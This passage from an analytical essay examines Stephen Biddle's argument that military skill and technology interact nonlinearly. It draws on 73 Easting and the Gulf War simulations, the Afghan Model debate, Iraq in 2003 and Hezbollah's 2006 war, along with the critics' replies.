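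Three cavalry troops, each about the size of a company, did the fighting. Shortly after 4 p.m. Captain H.R. McMaster's troop, with nine M1A1 tanks and 12 lightly armored Bradley vehicles, met a brigade of the Guard's Tawakalna Division and attacked at once. In about 40 minutes his troop hit 37 T-72s, the best tanks Iraq had, and 32 other armored vehicles. One M1A1 made the first three kills with three shots in less than ten seconds. The neighboring troops joined in, and by about 5 p.m. they had overrun the brigade. They later fought off Iraqi counterattacks.

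The Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles and suffered about 600 casualties. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American. Another American unit destroyed a second Bradley by mistake.

VII Corps had similar results elsewhere. At Medina Ridge an American brigade wiped out a Guard brigade of about the same size in 40 minutes without losing anyone. At Wadi Al Batin a single American battalion destroyed more than 160 armored vehicles and lost fewer than six. In all, the corps destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and lost no more than 36 armored vehicles to enemy fire.

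### Testing the usual explanations

About 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armored vehicles survived the air campaign. Biddle took his figures from an independent history of the bombing that the Air Force had commissioned. Iraq lost about 48 percent of its tanks from the air, but the Republican Guard lost less than 24 percent. Most people credited the air campaign with the outcome, but if they were right, few Iraqi tanks with willing crews should have remained when the ground attack began.

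Many of the Iraqi crews fought. At 73 Easting, Americans heard small-arms fire hitting their vehicles, and some Iraqi infantry hid until the attackers had driven past, then fired rockets at them from behind. One Iraqi battalion within earshot of the battle had hours to flee or surrender but stayed, and the Americans destroyed it after midnight. Biddle's lowest estimate counts only the five Iraqi divisions known to have resisted VII Corps. Those divisions had about 600 tanks and 600 other armored vehicles left.

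Biddle compared these forces with the Arab armies of 1967, which had 2,250 tanks and destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. At that rate, 1,200 Iraqi vehicles, the lowest estimate of how many resisted, should have destroyed about 160 Coalition vehicles. They destroyed about 40, so they did about four times worse than the Arab armies. If all 4,100 surviving vehicles fought, the Iraqis did nearly 14 times worse. The comparison is crude, as Biddle admits, because other weapons also destroy tanks. A fourfold gap is also easier to explain by ordinary causes than the tenfold difference in deaths.

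Advanced tanks alone do not explain the coalition's low losses. The American M1A1 had thermal sights, a powerful gun that stayed on target while the tank moved, depleted-uranium shells and advanced armor. The two US Marine divisions mostly used M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, which had none of these, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even as a share of their strength. Thousands of lightly armored Bradleys and hundreds of similar British vehicles also fought at close range, and very few were lost.

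Biddle found further evidence in the Mojave Desert, where the US Army trains its units against a resident opposing force with simulated T-72s. Visiting units with real M1A1s almost always lost. The resident force has an advantage because it fights over the same ground all year, while the visitors are new to it. Still, if having the M1A1 were enough to win, the visiting units should have won there too.

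The Coalition's flanking march and superior numbers don't explain the low losses either. The main battles against the Guard were frontal attacks on positions that faced the attackers. The Coalition had more troops overall, but at 73 Easting it attacked a larger force with 68 armored vehicles, and at Medina Ridge the two sides were about equal, whereas attackers normally want to far outnumber the defenders.

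The remaining explanation was the poor quality of the Iraqi army. Biddle accepted this as part of the answer but doubted that it was the whole answer, because other attackers with a large advantage in skill had still lost many more men. His examples are Israel in 1967, the British against the Italians in North Africa in 1941, and the Royal Marines against Argentine conscripts in 1982. This is the least secure of his tests, because nobody had measured the difference in skill in any of these wars. He could only say that the gap in 1991 was not obviously wider.

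Biddle proposed that the causes had multiplied one another's effects. Adding their separate effects together was a less plausible explanation, because the total would have to be very large and each cause looked weak where he could check it separately.

### How technology punished Iraqi mistakes

Western armies dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil, but the Republican Guard left its tanks on the surface and heaped loose sand into berms around them. The berms didn't stop shells, and crews saw rounds pass through both the sand and the vehicle behind it and keep going. The berms also gave away the tanks' positions, because nothing else rose above the flat plain. In the storm, an attacker with ordinary sights would have had to come within a few hundred meters to exploit this mistake. Thermal sights let the Americans exploit it from much further away, before the Iraqis could see them.

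The Guard also failed to warn its own troops. An army normally posts scouts in front of its main position, and they can give warning with one word by radio. Their commander can even arrange to treat a missed check-in as an alarm. The Iraqi outposts at 73 Easting apparently sent nothing before the Americans destroyed them, and nobody acted on their silence. A captured lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when the turret of the next tank blew off.

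Coalition control of the air made this mistake far more damaging. Over several weeks, Iraqi crews had learned that aircraft targeted vehicles, so they left few men inside and ran to shelters when explosions began. Many did the same when American tanks opened fire. In one troop's sector, the Americans observed no return fire until 18 minutes after first contact with the main position. The bombing had helped to keep even tanks it had not hit from firing. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the armored vehicles it destroyed were empty, which helps explain how its old tanks did so well.

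Iraqi artillery gave almost no useful support. Its crews couldn't shift their fire onto moving vehicles, or even concentrate it on a fixed point as the Americans drove past. When the Tawakalna counterattacked after dark, it used almost no shellfire or smoke to hinder the American gunners, whose thermal sights worked as well at night as by day. The threat of air attack had already made it harder for Iraqi commanders to move and coordinate their forces.

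These mistakes would have hurt any twentieth-century army, but Biddle argued that such mistakes had grown more dangerous as weapons improved. The Americans also needed the skill to exploit them. Their crews hit with 85 percent of their shots, and they had kept a tight formation through a long advance in a sandstorm.

### The simulation experiments

Biddle could test this idea because 73 Easting was unusually well documented. Researchers surveyed the battlefield soon afterwards, interviewed the participants and reconstructed the movements of individual vehicles. Christenson and Zirkle entered these data into Janus, a US Army computer simulation that represents each tank and missile launcher separately and calculates which ones see, hit and destroy each other. Biddle built his experiments on their work. He kept the historical positions and routes, changed the Iraqi mistakes, the American technology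 or the American formation, and reran the simulation.

His base case had two Iraqi mistakes, the berms and the lack of warning. The Americans had thermal sights, the indirect benefits of air supremacy and a well-organized formation. They lost two vehicles on average, close to the real battle, and the Iraqis lost 86. The seven variations gave these results:

| Case | Iraqi mistakes | American side | American vehicles lost |
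|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Berms and no warning | Thermal sights, air supremacy, good formation | 2 |
| A | Neither | As in the base case | Almost 50 |
| B | No warning | As in the base case | 5 |
| C | Berms | As in the base case | About 2 |
| D | Berms | No thermal sights | 39 |
| E | Berms and no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| F | Berms and no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
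| G | Berms and no warning | Both technologies, strung-out formation | More than 25 |

In case A the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their force, and Iraqi losses fell to about 30, although neither side's equipment had changed. Each simulated Iraqi tank sat completely below ground, with only its commander looking out, and drove up a ramp to shoot once he saw a target. In a sandstorm that meant waiting until the Americans were close. The Americans could see a long way through their thermal sights, but the tanks weren't exposed until then.

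The table also shows what Biddle meant by a nonlinear interaction. Digging the tanks in properly, with still no warning, raised American losses from two vehicles to five. Giving warning, with the tanks still behind berms, barely changed American losses. Correcting both mistakes raised losses by nearly 48 vehicles over the base case, compared with about three if the separate effects had simply added up. Either mistake alone let the Americans win with few losses, so the Iraqis gained almost nothing until they had corrected both.

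The value of a technology varied in the same way. Removing thermal sights raised American losses by 14 vehicles, from two to 16, against Iraqis who made both mistakes, and by about 37 against Iraqis who had been alert but stayed behind their berms. Without the sights, the Americans could still catch many of the first group's crews outside their tanks, but they had no other large advantage over the second group.

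Biddle makes the same point about the attacker in Case G, where he split the regiment into nine small lines three kilometers apart, as a poorly trained force might arrive after a long march. The Americans still destroyed many Iraqi tanks at long range, but each line was too weak to destroy them all before the survivors could see it.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions. Janus gives both sides American-quality crews unless someone programs a mistake, so even the base-case Iraqis were far better at shooting and at maintaining their vehicles than the real ones. Case A represents something close to an American army with Iraqi equipment, so it doesn't show that Iraq needed only better-dug positions and working radios. When Army analysts ran their own version with the Iraqi tanks in shallower positions, their turrets always showing, improved defenses made much less difference. The simulated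 Americans also kept to their historical routes while their losses mounted. One of the regiment's officers said his plan would have been the same, but a real commander who had lost a third of his vehicles might have stopped and called for artillery.

The experiments also give little support to Biddle's broader suggestion that new weapons barely change the outcome of battles between equally skilled armies. None of his seven variations removes American technology from a battle against an error-free defense. Case A shows that the technology could not keep losses low against skilled opponents, but the Americans might have lost even more without it.

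Christenson and Zirkle emphasized the technology more. When they gave both sides thermal sights, the Americans lost almost two vehicles for each Iraqi one. When they also turned the Iraqi vehicles to face the attack, the Americans lost nearly their whole force. In clear weather, with only the Americans using thermal sights, losses were about equal. Christenson and Zirkle concluded that superior sensors were a major cause of the result. However, they averaged only three runs for each case and left out the aircraft that would have flown in good weather.

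Daniels and Petty (2012) rebuilt the battle in a different program in *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model*. The simulated Iraqis kept destroying too many American vehicles. The simulation matched the real result only after Daniels and Petty cut the accuracy of the T-72's gun to a tenth of its original value and that of the main Iraqi troop carrier's gun to a quarter. The program's developers attributed the difference to poor Iraqi training, motivation and leadership. That supports Biddle less than it seems to, because Daniels and Petty chose the cuts to reproduce the real result. They also let both sides see 1,000 meters, whereas Christenson and Zirkle had limited ordinary sights to 400. The cuts to Iraqi accuracy may therefore partly make up for an American advantage in vision that the simulation left out. Daniels and Petty added that the outcome of the battle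 itself might have been a fluke.

### The price of error

The experiments show that skill matters, but also that technology makes an enormous difference against an unskilled army. Against badly deployed Iraqis, the Americans lost 40 vehicles when they had neither thermal sights nor air supremacy, and two when they had both. In cases B and C, a half-learned system gave the army little protection against this technology.

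Biddle compared new technology to a wedge between skilled and unskilled armies. He expected the results of future wars to vary more, with quick victories and few losses against some opponents and heavy losses against others. He thought many armies were no better than Iraq's and that the United States could beat another of them with equally few losses on different ground, so he did not dismiss 1991 as a fluke caused by flat desert or Saddam's blunders.

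Biddle concluded that the Pentagon should not pay for new weapons by cutting training. New equipment would help most against enemies the United States could already defeat easily. If American skills declined, an opponent who bought advanced weapons might do to American troops what they had done to the Republican Guard.

China's military took a different lesson from the war. It responded by pursuing digital networks and operations that combined its services, according to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018). Chinese military writers mentioned personnel quality but gave it less weight. In the article's view, military history supports Biddle "up to a point."

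### The objections of 1997

*International Security*, which had published Biddle's article, printed three critiques of it the following year. He answered them point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997).

Daryl Press, a political scientist, argued that the Coalition had more advantages than it needed, since either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough on its own. As evidence that skill was enough, he cited the Burqan oil field in Kuwait, where Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss. As evidence that technology was enough, he cited Wadi Al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fought from close range and still could not stop the M1A1.

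Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan had mostly been defending. Defenders have often beaten off clumsy attacks with few losses, and in 1973 one Israeli general did so against an Iraqi armored division with none. The puzzle was how the Coalition could repeatedly attack prepared positions and lose so few. Press had noted that the Marines also counterattacked, but those counterattacks hit Iraqis who were moving or gathering to attack, and such encounters especially favor the more skilled side.

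Biddle denied that fighting at close range at Wadi Al Batin meant the Iraqis were skilled. At least 76 T-72s, firing from stationary positions at point-blank range, scored only between four and 11 hits. But they destroyed four M1A1s, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tank was nearly invulnerable. The M1A1's side and rear armor was much thinner than its front armor, and a trained defender waits for a shot at the side. An American study of Sherman tanks in the Second World War had found that 70 percent of German hits struck the sides or rear. An army also has thousands of lighter vehicles that even the best tank cannot replace.

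Biddle's argument about casualties is stronger than Press's. Neither of Press's battles shows an attacker breaking through a competent defense with losses as low as those of 1991. But Press also asked whether the Coalition would have won a lopsided victory anyway, and his first claim is strong on that question. Biddle accepted that superior skill alone had produced a one-sided result in 1967. A government deciding whether it can win a war may care more about whether it would win decisively than about whether it will lose one soldier in 300 or one in 3,000.

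In the same reply, Biddle suggested that Iraq would have done about as badly with American equipment. Christenson and Zirkle's simulations seem to contradict him, since the Iraqis won once they had thermal sights, but their simulated Iraqis shot as well as Americans, unlike the real ones. Nobody has simulated crews as unskilled as Iraq's using American sights, which would settle the question.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts thought a better explanation was "situation awareness", by which they meant that the Coalition understood what was happening around it and the Iraqis did not. They linked this to friction, a term the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used for everything that goes wrong in war and makes simple things difficult. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts uses the Gulf War as evidence that friction persists despite modern technology. He and Mahnken also complained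 that Biddle had based his case almost entirely on a simulation of one short battle and left out air power.

The complaint about the simulation was unfair. The simulation took up about eight of the article's 40 pages, and Biddle had tested the rival explanations with evidence from the whole war. On awareness, he pointed out that Mahnken and Watts had used the battles of Khafji and Burqan as illustrations, but the Iraqis had surprised the Coalition at the start of both and the Coalition had still won. He also thought their idea was too vague to test, because they had not said how to measure awareness or what evidence would count against the idea.

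Their point is still valid as part of Biddle's explanation. A thermal sight helps its user locate the enemy, and a scout's radio message does the same for a defender. Cases A to F are largely about which side sees the other first. Biddle conceded that accurate perception was important and attributed it to combining skilled people with the right equipment.

Mahnken and Watts also wrote that Biddle's analysis could not rule out a future revolution driven by technology. Biddle agreed, and had said so in 1996. His evidence came from the weapons of 1991, and he argued only that the Gulf War, widely cited as proof of a revolution, did not prove one. In his view, people who predict radical change have to supply the evidence for it.

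Thomas Keaney also thought Biddle had undervalued bombing, and this was his main objection. Press disagreed, arguing in a later article that the bombing had not seriously weakened Iraq's ability to fight. However, the blog post *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007) finds his evidence inconclusive.

Keaney argued that air attacks had left the Iraqis unable to move, reinforce or coordinate, so coalition ground forces met only isolated resistance. He considered 73 Easting atypical. He also thought that comparing tanks with tanks hid the real change, because revolutions usually come from one kind of weapon or force facing a different kind, such as aircraft against ground troops.

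Biddle answered that the Iraqis had moved about five divisions into the path of VII Corps after the ground war began. This blocking force had at least 1,200 armored vehicles on a front of more than 80 kilometers, and 73 Easting involved only about 100 of them. The other battles against the blocking force ended in much the same way. He added that aircraft had been attacking ground troops since the First World War, so combat between different kinds of weapons was not new.

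He also rejected the idea that bombing had made the Iraqis incompetent. He wrote that they had fought no better against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air. That claim is too sweeping, since Talmadge showed that some Iraqi units fought well in 1988 after Saddam relaxed his control over them. Even so, bombing cannot explain why engineers piled up sand instead of digging, or why nobody had arranged regular check-ins with the scouts.

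Keaney's objection is strongest for the part of the Iraqi army that Biddle studied least. Biddle wanted to explain the loss rate of the whole war, and 26 of Iraq's 43 divisions were conscript infantry, most of whom surrendered. He suspected that they had never been willing to fight, but weeks of bombing can only have made surrender more attractive. Air supremacy also hid the Coalition's move into the western desert, when transport vehicles passed a given point once a minute for 21 days. It mattered a great deal in Biddle's own runs too, where removing it raised American losses from 16 vehicles in case E to 40 in case F.

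## Precision weapons in Afghanistan, Iraq and Lebanon, 2001 to 2006

In 1991 bombers weakened the Iraqi army, but an enormous ground force still had to defeat it. Ten years later the United States helped overthrow the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan, with almost no ground troops of its own. The Taliban had sheltered al Qaeda, the organization behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. American bombing began on 7 October. Mazar-i-Sharif, the main city of the north, fell on 10 November, and Kabul, the capital, fell three days later. The Taliban leaders fled Kandahar, their last stronghold, on the night of 6 December.

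*Airpower, Afghanistan, and the Future of Warfare* (Wills, 2006) describes this method as an improvisation by American planners. Afghanistan has no coast, the United States had few close friends among its neighbors, and the military expected to need months to prepare a major ground operation. So it sent small teams of special forces to the Northern Alliance, a group of Afghan militias with about 15,000 fighters that had held the Taliban to a stalemate. The first two weeks of bombing had achieved little because the country had few fixed targets. Once the teams arrived, they could mark a trench or a tank with a laser, or work out its GPS coordinates, and an aircraft overhead could hit it.

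This combination of special forces, precision weapons and a local allied army became known as the Afghan Model. Its supporters concluded that American commandos and bombs had turned a weak militia into a winning army, and that the model would work almost anywhere, since nearly every hostile government has local enemies. Senior civilian officials at the Pentagon reportedly wanted to use it against Iraq. Some analysts proposed deep cuts in ordinary ground troops to pay for more aircraft and special forces. Skeptics, including Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, thought Afghanistan was too unusual to copy.

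### What would have to be true

*Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle 2002) sets out three conditions the Afghan model would have to meet to work almost anywhere. Special forces and sensors would have to find the important targets from a distance, precision weapons would have to destroy them, and local allies would have to do little more than guard the American teams, deal with a few survivors and occupy abandoned ground. Biddle emphasized the allies' task because armies differ so much in ability. Good armies have always been able to win with air support, so the model is revolutionary only if it works with bad ones.

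Biddle interviewed 46 American participants, from special forces sergeants to the general who commanded the last big battle, and inspected that battlefield in April 2002. He had no comparable interviews with Taliban or al Qaeda fighters, so he inferred their methods from what Americans saw and from the positions the fighters left behind.

Biddle also checked whether local peculiarities explained the victory, and concluded that the campaign was neither a revolution nor a fluke. Afghan commanders change sides more readily than most, but the Taliban had already lost the decisive battle in the north when about 3,000 of them surrendered around Mazar-i-Sharif and up to 5,000 at Konduz. The Americans didn't have time to rebuild their allies' army either. The first significant weapons delivery to Abdul Rashid Dostum, the warlord who led the northern advance, arrived at two in the morning on the day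 of that battle.

### From exposed targets to hidden ones

The early fighting went much as the model's supporters described it. At the village of Bishqab on 21 October, American observers spotted Taliban positions from 8 to 10 kilometers away. The Taliban had dug in on ridge crests, where they stood out against the sky, and some climbed out to look at bomb craters while the Americans watched. On 18 November a column of Taliban vehicles drove up an exposed road to retake Tarin Kowt, north of Kandahar. The local militia was ready to abandon the town, but American commandos on a nearby ridge called in aircraft, which wrecked the column.

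Most of these victims were Afghan Taliban, many of whom had little or no military training and went home at harvest time. The foreign fighters, many of them from al Qaeda, made up less than a quarter of the Taliban's 40,000 to 50,000 troops, but al Qaeda's camps had given its recruits training similar to a Western army's. From late October the foreign fighters did a growing share of the fighting, and Biddle found that the Americans had much more trouble seeing them.

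Dostum's advance met the defenders at the hamlet of Bai Beche, in an old Soviet trench system. The special forces team knew where the trenches were but could not locate all the fighting positions in them, so it had the whole system bombed for more than two days. Enough defenders survived to drive back Dostum's first cavalry charge on 5 November. The Americans then called for more bombs and warned the cavalry to prepare for another attack. The cavalry mistook the warning for an order to charge. The bombs landed seconds before the horsemen arrived, much closer to them than safety rules allowed. The horsemen galloped through the smoke and came out behind the defenders, who fled.

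At Bai Beche, suppression was followed at once by an assault, a sequence that the infantry of 1918 had rehearsed with their gunners but that happened here by accident. Dostum might eventually have taken the position without the mistake, but the battle, which opened the way to Mazar-i-Sharif, was close.

Al Qaeda fighters hid even better in the south. Along Highway 4, south of Kandahar, they waited undetected in culverts and burned-out vehicles until their fire drove back an advance by Afghan allies of the United States. Others used dry stream beds to come within 100 to 200 meters of American and allied positions before opening fire. At the village of Sayed Slim Kalay, north of Kandahar, between 2 and 4 December, hidden defenders again surprised the Americans and their allies, who drove off a counterattack after it got within rifle range.

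The best measure of what sensors could find comes from Operation Anaconda in March 2002, an attack on al Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley in eastern Afghanistan. Before the battle, the Americans concentrated every available surveillance system on an area of about ten by ten kilometers. According to Biddle, this surveillance detected fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions eventually identified. Ground troops discovered the rest, mostly when they came under fire. The true share may have been lower, because the count excludes any positions the Americans never found.

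Biddle's photograph of one such position shows why. Overhanging rock hid it from above, and there was no visible sign of anyone in it even from almost point-blank range. Its occupants could avoid using radios and move in small groups dressed like local herdsmen.

### The comparison with 1916

A well-built position could survive several bombs even after it was found. During Anaconda, American aircraft bombed a hill called Objective Ginger for more than a week, but al Qaeda fighters there still fired on the infantry who reached them. One command post had five craters around it from 2,000-pound guided bombs, but its garrison fought until the infantry overran it.

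Biddle compared these defenders with the trench garrisons of the First World War. At Verdun in 1916, by his figures, German guns fired about 1,200 tons of explosive at the French in two days, more than the power of a small nuclear warhead, and enough Frenchmen survived to stop the attack. In March 1944 about 300 tons of bombs, the weight of 300 of the large guided bombs used in Afghanistan, fell on the Italian village of Cassino, which measured only 500 by 700 meters. The Germans in the ruins still held off the infantry attack that followed. Bombardment killed many defenders in all these battles, but a few survivors with automatic weapons can stop attackers who walk forward in a crowd.

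Biddle also cites Messines in 1917 as a defense that held, but this is a weaker example, because the British captured the ridge on the first day after exploding enormous mines under the German trenches. The weight of explosive is also a poor measure of precision bombing, which is meant to do the same damage with fewer bombs. Biddle answered that old bombardments had not failed for lack of accuracy, since they had reduced Cassino to rubble. That is a fair reply about buildings, but accuracy does matter against men in a concealed hole. Even a guided bomb needs a target location, though, and in Afghanistan the exact spot was often unknown.

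Better sensors could therefore weaken the comparison with 1916. Wills expected radar that sees through foliage, very small drones and bombs that burrow into the earth to make it harder for the enemy to hide. Biddle had already argued that cover is common almost everywhere. He noted that more than 26 percent of Somalia is wooded or urban, as is 34 percent of Georgia and 46 percent of the Philippines. Wills pointed out that the rest of the land, 74 percent in Somalia's case, may be suitable for air attack.

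Biddle's figures for the Goodwood battlefield in Normandy are more relevant to this dispute. Woods and buildings now cover only 26 percent of the land there, but more than 80 percent of the one-kilometer squares contain some. The distance to the nearest trees matters more to a soldier than how much of the country is forest. On ground like that, a small unit can usually find somewhere to hide, though a column of tanks may not.

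### How good the allies had to be

Two attacks at the Arghestan Bridge, near Kandahar airport, come close to a controlled experiment. On 5 December, a militia attacked a dug-in al Qaeda position. The commander of the special forces attached to the militia called it "an armed mob". Its men bunched together in the open, did little to suppress the defenders and failed repeatedly, despite American air support. The next day, troops under Haji Gul Alai took over. They spread out, used the terrain, fired to cover each other's moves and timed their advance to the bombing. They captured the position.

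Both groups attacked the same target with the same kind of air support, so Biddle attributed the difference in outcome to skill. The comparison was imperfect because the defenders had already endured a day of bombing and attacks when the better troops arrived. Still, the account avoids a risk in any theory of military skill, that an analyst will call the winners skilled because they won. The special forces commander described how each group moved, which would distinguish the two even if nobody knew the result.

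In Biddle's view, Tora Bora showed what happened when America's Afghan allies would not fight. American bombers struck al Qaeda's cave complexes there for much of December 2001, but the Afghan militias were reluctant to go in after the survivors. Many al Qaeda fighters, probably including bin Laden, escaped to Pakistan. During Anaconda, another Afghan force was supposed to drive al Qaeda out of three villages, but fire from the surrounding slopes pinned it down and it withdrew.

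Biddle found a similar pattern in Vietnam. In 1971 the South Vietnamese attacked into Laos with American air support, against an enemy well practiced in defense, and retreated with heavy losses. In 1972 American aircraft helped them stop a North Vietnamese armored offensive, whose commanders had little experience of such attacks and left their tanks and troops exposed. Biddle conceded that he could not separate the effect of skill from the advantage of defending, because the side with American air support was attacking in 1971 and defending in 1972.

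Biddle concluded that the Afghan Model needs allies whose skill, motivation and equipment are at least broadly comparable to the enemy's. American air power can turn a stalemate into a rout when the two sides are about equal, as it did in northern Afghanistan, but it may not be enough when the enemy is much better.

### The case for weak allies

Andres, Wills and Griffith (2005), who all had ties to the US Air Force's Air University, thought this far too pessimistic. In *Winning With Allies*, they argued that about 50 special forces soldiers had done what planners had expected to need 50,000 ground troops for. They thought the model gave the United States more leverage in diplomacy as well as war, because it needed few American soldiers and left local people in charge afterwards. The last claim looks much weaker for Afghanistan since the Taliban returned to power in 2021, but the military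 argument doesn't depend on it.

Wills argued that allies need enough skill to carry out the plan the Americans give them, and that their skill relative to the enemy's matters less. If their job is only to make the enemy stand and reveal himself so that aircraft can hit him, he thought willingness to fight may matter more than skill. The Taliban outnumbered the Northern Alliance by nearly three to one and had artillery and some 450 armored vehicles, while most of the Alliance's men had small arms and moved on foot or horseback. At Mazar-i-Sharif, about 2,000 Alliance attackers defeated 5,000 Taliban defenders.

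Seen this way, Tora Bora and Anaconda were failures of American planning. The Afghan militias had little quarrel with al Qaeda; their enemy was the Taliban, who had just fallen. One commander took 700 soldiers to Tora Bora with a few hours' notice and no food. The mountains rose above 10,000 feet, and an American special forces colonel doubted that any army's infantry could have sealed them off. The Americans told their Afghan allies the details of the Anaconda plan only 72 hours in advance and had no worked-out alternative in case the Afghans failed. Wills also pointed out that perhaps two thirds of the enemy at Anaconda got away, although hundreds of well-trained American troops fought there.

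These are good reasons not to blame the militias for everything that went wrong, but they contradict Biddle less than Wills suggests, because Biddle had already included motivation among his conditions. A plan that suits weak allies must also require little of them, and whether that is possible depends on the enemy. A militia that can pin down soldiers who are afraid to leave their trenches can't easily dislodge soldiers who hide well and shoot accurately, under any plan.

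The 2003 campaign in northern Iraq provided new evidence for both sides of the debate. Turkey refused to let an American infantry division cross its territory, so about 50 special forces teams joined the Kurdish peshmerga fighters. Their main task was to keep 13 Iraqi divisions from moving south to defend Baghdad. Wills describes the Kurds' skill in attack as "nonexistent", and they had few weapons to use against tanks. On 3 April one team and its Kurdish allies fought off two attacks by a battalion-sized Iraqi force, and aircraft drove the Iraqis back as they were about to outflank the defenders. At Debecka Pass, American soldiers with Javelin antitank missiles stopped an Iraqi armored attack, but an American aircraft bombed the wrong position, killing 17 Kurds.

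The Kurds' success is a problem for Biddle, who had written in 2002 that they were even less capable than the Iraqi army. It also suggests that allies don't need equipment equal to the enemy's when aircraft can make up the difference. But Wills's own witness, a special forces captain who fought there, considered the Kurds as skilled as the Iraqis and better motivated, which is close to what Biddle's theory requires. Much of the Kurds' task was also to hold Iraqi divisions in place, which is easier than breaking through them.

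Biddle (2005) answered his critics in the same issue of *International Security*, in *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare*. He agreed that the model had been extremely lethal, even without American ground troops, when allies roughly matched their enemies in skill and motivation. But he argued that allies who fell short of this had been unable to exploit American air power, and that the evidence from Iraq had not changed this. Both sides agreed that the model could work again but disagreed about how often, which depends on how many future enemies fight like the Afghan Taliban and how many like al Qaeda.

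### Iraq in 2003

The main invasion of Iraq did not use the Afghan Model. In 2002 Biddle had warned against trying it there, because Saddam Hussein's exiled opponents had no army and nobody could train one quickly. The United States and Britain sent their own troops, but far fewer than in 1991. The force had one British division, one of US Marines and two of the US Army, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. It entered Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad less than three weeks later.

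Many observers attributed the quick victory in Iraq in 2003, with few Coalition casualties, to speed, precision bombing and better information, which they thought had let a small force paralyze a large one. Biddle joined an Army War College team that interviewed participants on both sides. He explained the victory much as he had explained the one in 1991, by the combination of Coalition technology and Iraqi incompetence.

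The Iraqis gave precision weapons easy targets. Many Republican Guard units prepared positions in open country outside Baghdad, often just holes without overhead cover. Buildings would have hidden them better, but Saddam feared a coup and kept most of the Guard out of the capital. In the southern cities, many irregular fighters charged American armored vehicles in the open, on foot or in pickup trucks, instead of waiting indoors for the Americans to come close.

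Iraqi troops who survived the bombing often shot badly. Biddle told a congressional committee in October 2003 about a Republican Guard tank battalion west of Baghdad that caught American vehicles from the side, where their armor is weakest. The Iraqis fired at least 16 rounds, some from only 800 to 1,000 meters, and missed every time. Better American tanks cannot explain why Iraqi shells missed them. But the Americans' sights and guns let them exploit the misses immediately, and their armor would have stopped some of the hits that a slightly better crew might have scored.

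This explanation is hard to test from the 2003 war alone. Hardly any Iraqi units fought well, and the invading divisions all had advanced weapons and air support, so no battle in the campaign had one cause without the other. Biddle's view of 2003 therefore relies on his earlier work, especially the 73 Easting simulations. Supporters of military transformation had predicted that a much smaller army could beat Iraq quickly, and many of their critics had doubted it. The war showed that it could, but not that the same army could beat a skilled enemy as easily.

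### Hezbollah in 2006

Israel met a more skilled enemy in southern Lebanon three years later. Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia movement armed by Iran, captured two Israeli soldiers in a raid on 12 July 2006. Israel relied heavily on its air force, one of the best in the world, and added larger ground attacks as the 34-day war went on. Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets into Israel and was still firing on the last day. Nearly 120 Israeli soldiers died.

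Many American analysts saw Hezbollah as a guerrilla force with modern missiles and a talent for publicity. They used the war to argue for rebuilding the US military around light infantry, advisers and police work, since American troops were already fighting guerrillas in Iraq. Others thought Hezbollah had fought like a regular army. In *The 2006 Lebanon Campaign and the Future of Warfare*, Biddle and Friedman (2008) tried to settle the question by looking at how Hezbollah's fighters had behaved. They interviewed 36 Israeli officers who had seen Hezbollah fight, but had no systematic access to Hezbollah's members.

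A textbook guerrilla leaves before attackers get close enough to trap him, while a soldier defending a position stays and accepts that risk. To judge which way Hezbollah fought, Biddle and Friedman compared how long firefights lasted, how near the attackers came and how often the defenders counterattacked. They also asked whether Hezbollah's fighters wore uniforms and whether they hid among civilians.

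Biddle and Friedman concluded that Hezbollah had fought in a way between the two types, but nearer to a regular army than most people expected. It tried to hold ground, partly to protect its rocket launch sites, and it relied more on terrain than on civilians for concealment. But it gave up ground too readily, and depended too much on minefields and harassing fire, to count as a fully conventional army. They added that most armies, including those of states, have always mixed the two.

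Hezbollah's fighters were good at cover and concealment, building positions, holding their fire and aiming mortars, but poor at large maneuvers, combining different weapons and shooting rifles. Still, they hid and prepared their positions far better than the Iraqi army had in either of its wars with the United States. According to Biddle and Friedman, Hezbollah also inflicted more Israeli casualties per fighter than any of the Arab state armies that had fought Israel in 1956, 1967, 1973 or 1982.

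That last comparison makes a small force look more effective than it was. Hezbollah had only a few thousand fighters in the south, and each had many Israelis to shoot at, while the Arab states' totals included many soldiers who never came near the fighting. Hezbollah was also mostly defending, usually from positions it had chosen. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that Israel's aircraft and guided weapons had made skilled defenders on the ground obsolete.

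The war left Biddle puzzled that Hezbollah, whose only state backing was in supplies, had mastered methods that several Arab states had not. In the 2008 study, he and Friedman called for research on how common such mastery was among armed groups and what caused it. Their other examples included Al Qaeda's stands at Bai Beche and in the Shah-i-Kot valley.

Biddle answered in *Nonstate Warfare* (2021), which compares Hezbollah with the Viet Cong, a Shia militia in Iraq, a Somali faction and the forces that fought over Croatia in the 1990s. He argues that modern weapons push states and nonstate groups toward similar methods, in which troops hold some ground but disperse and give way under pressure. Whether a group can fight this way depends mainly on its internal politics. It needs institutions that do not depend on one leader's personal ties, and its members must believe that the war threatens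 their survival. Hezbollah met both conditions, but the Somali faction, which relied on clan bargains and personal loyalty, did not and fought less capably as a result. This partly explains which armed forces will master difficult methods, a question that *Military Power* had left largely open.

### How quickly defenders adapt

Special forces directed their first air strikes in Afghanistan on 21 October. By the next day, Americans were reporting that the Taliban had smeared mud on their vehicles as camouflage. Two weeks later, the defenders of Bai Beche were fighting from covered trenches, and by March al Qaeda was building dummy positions to draw fire. Later armies would have to adapt just as quickly to drones, which gave precision fire to much smaller units.

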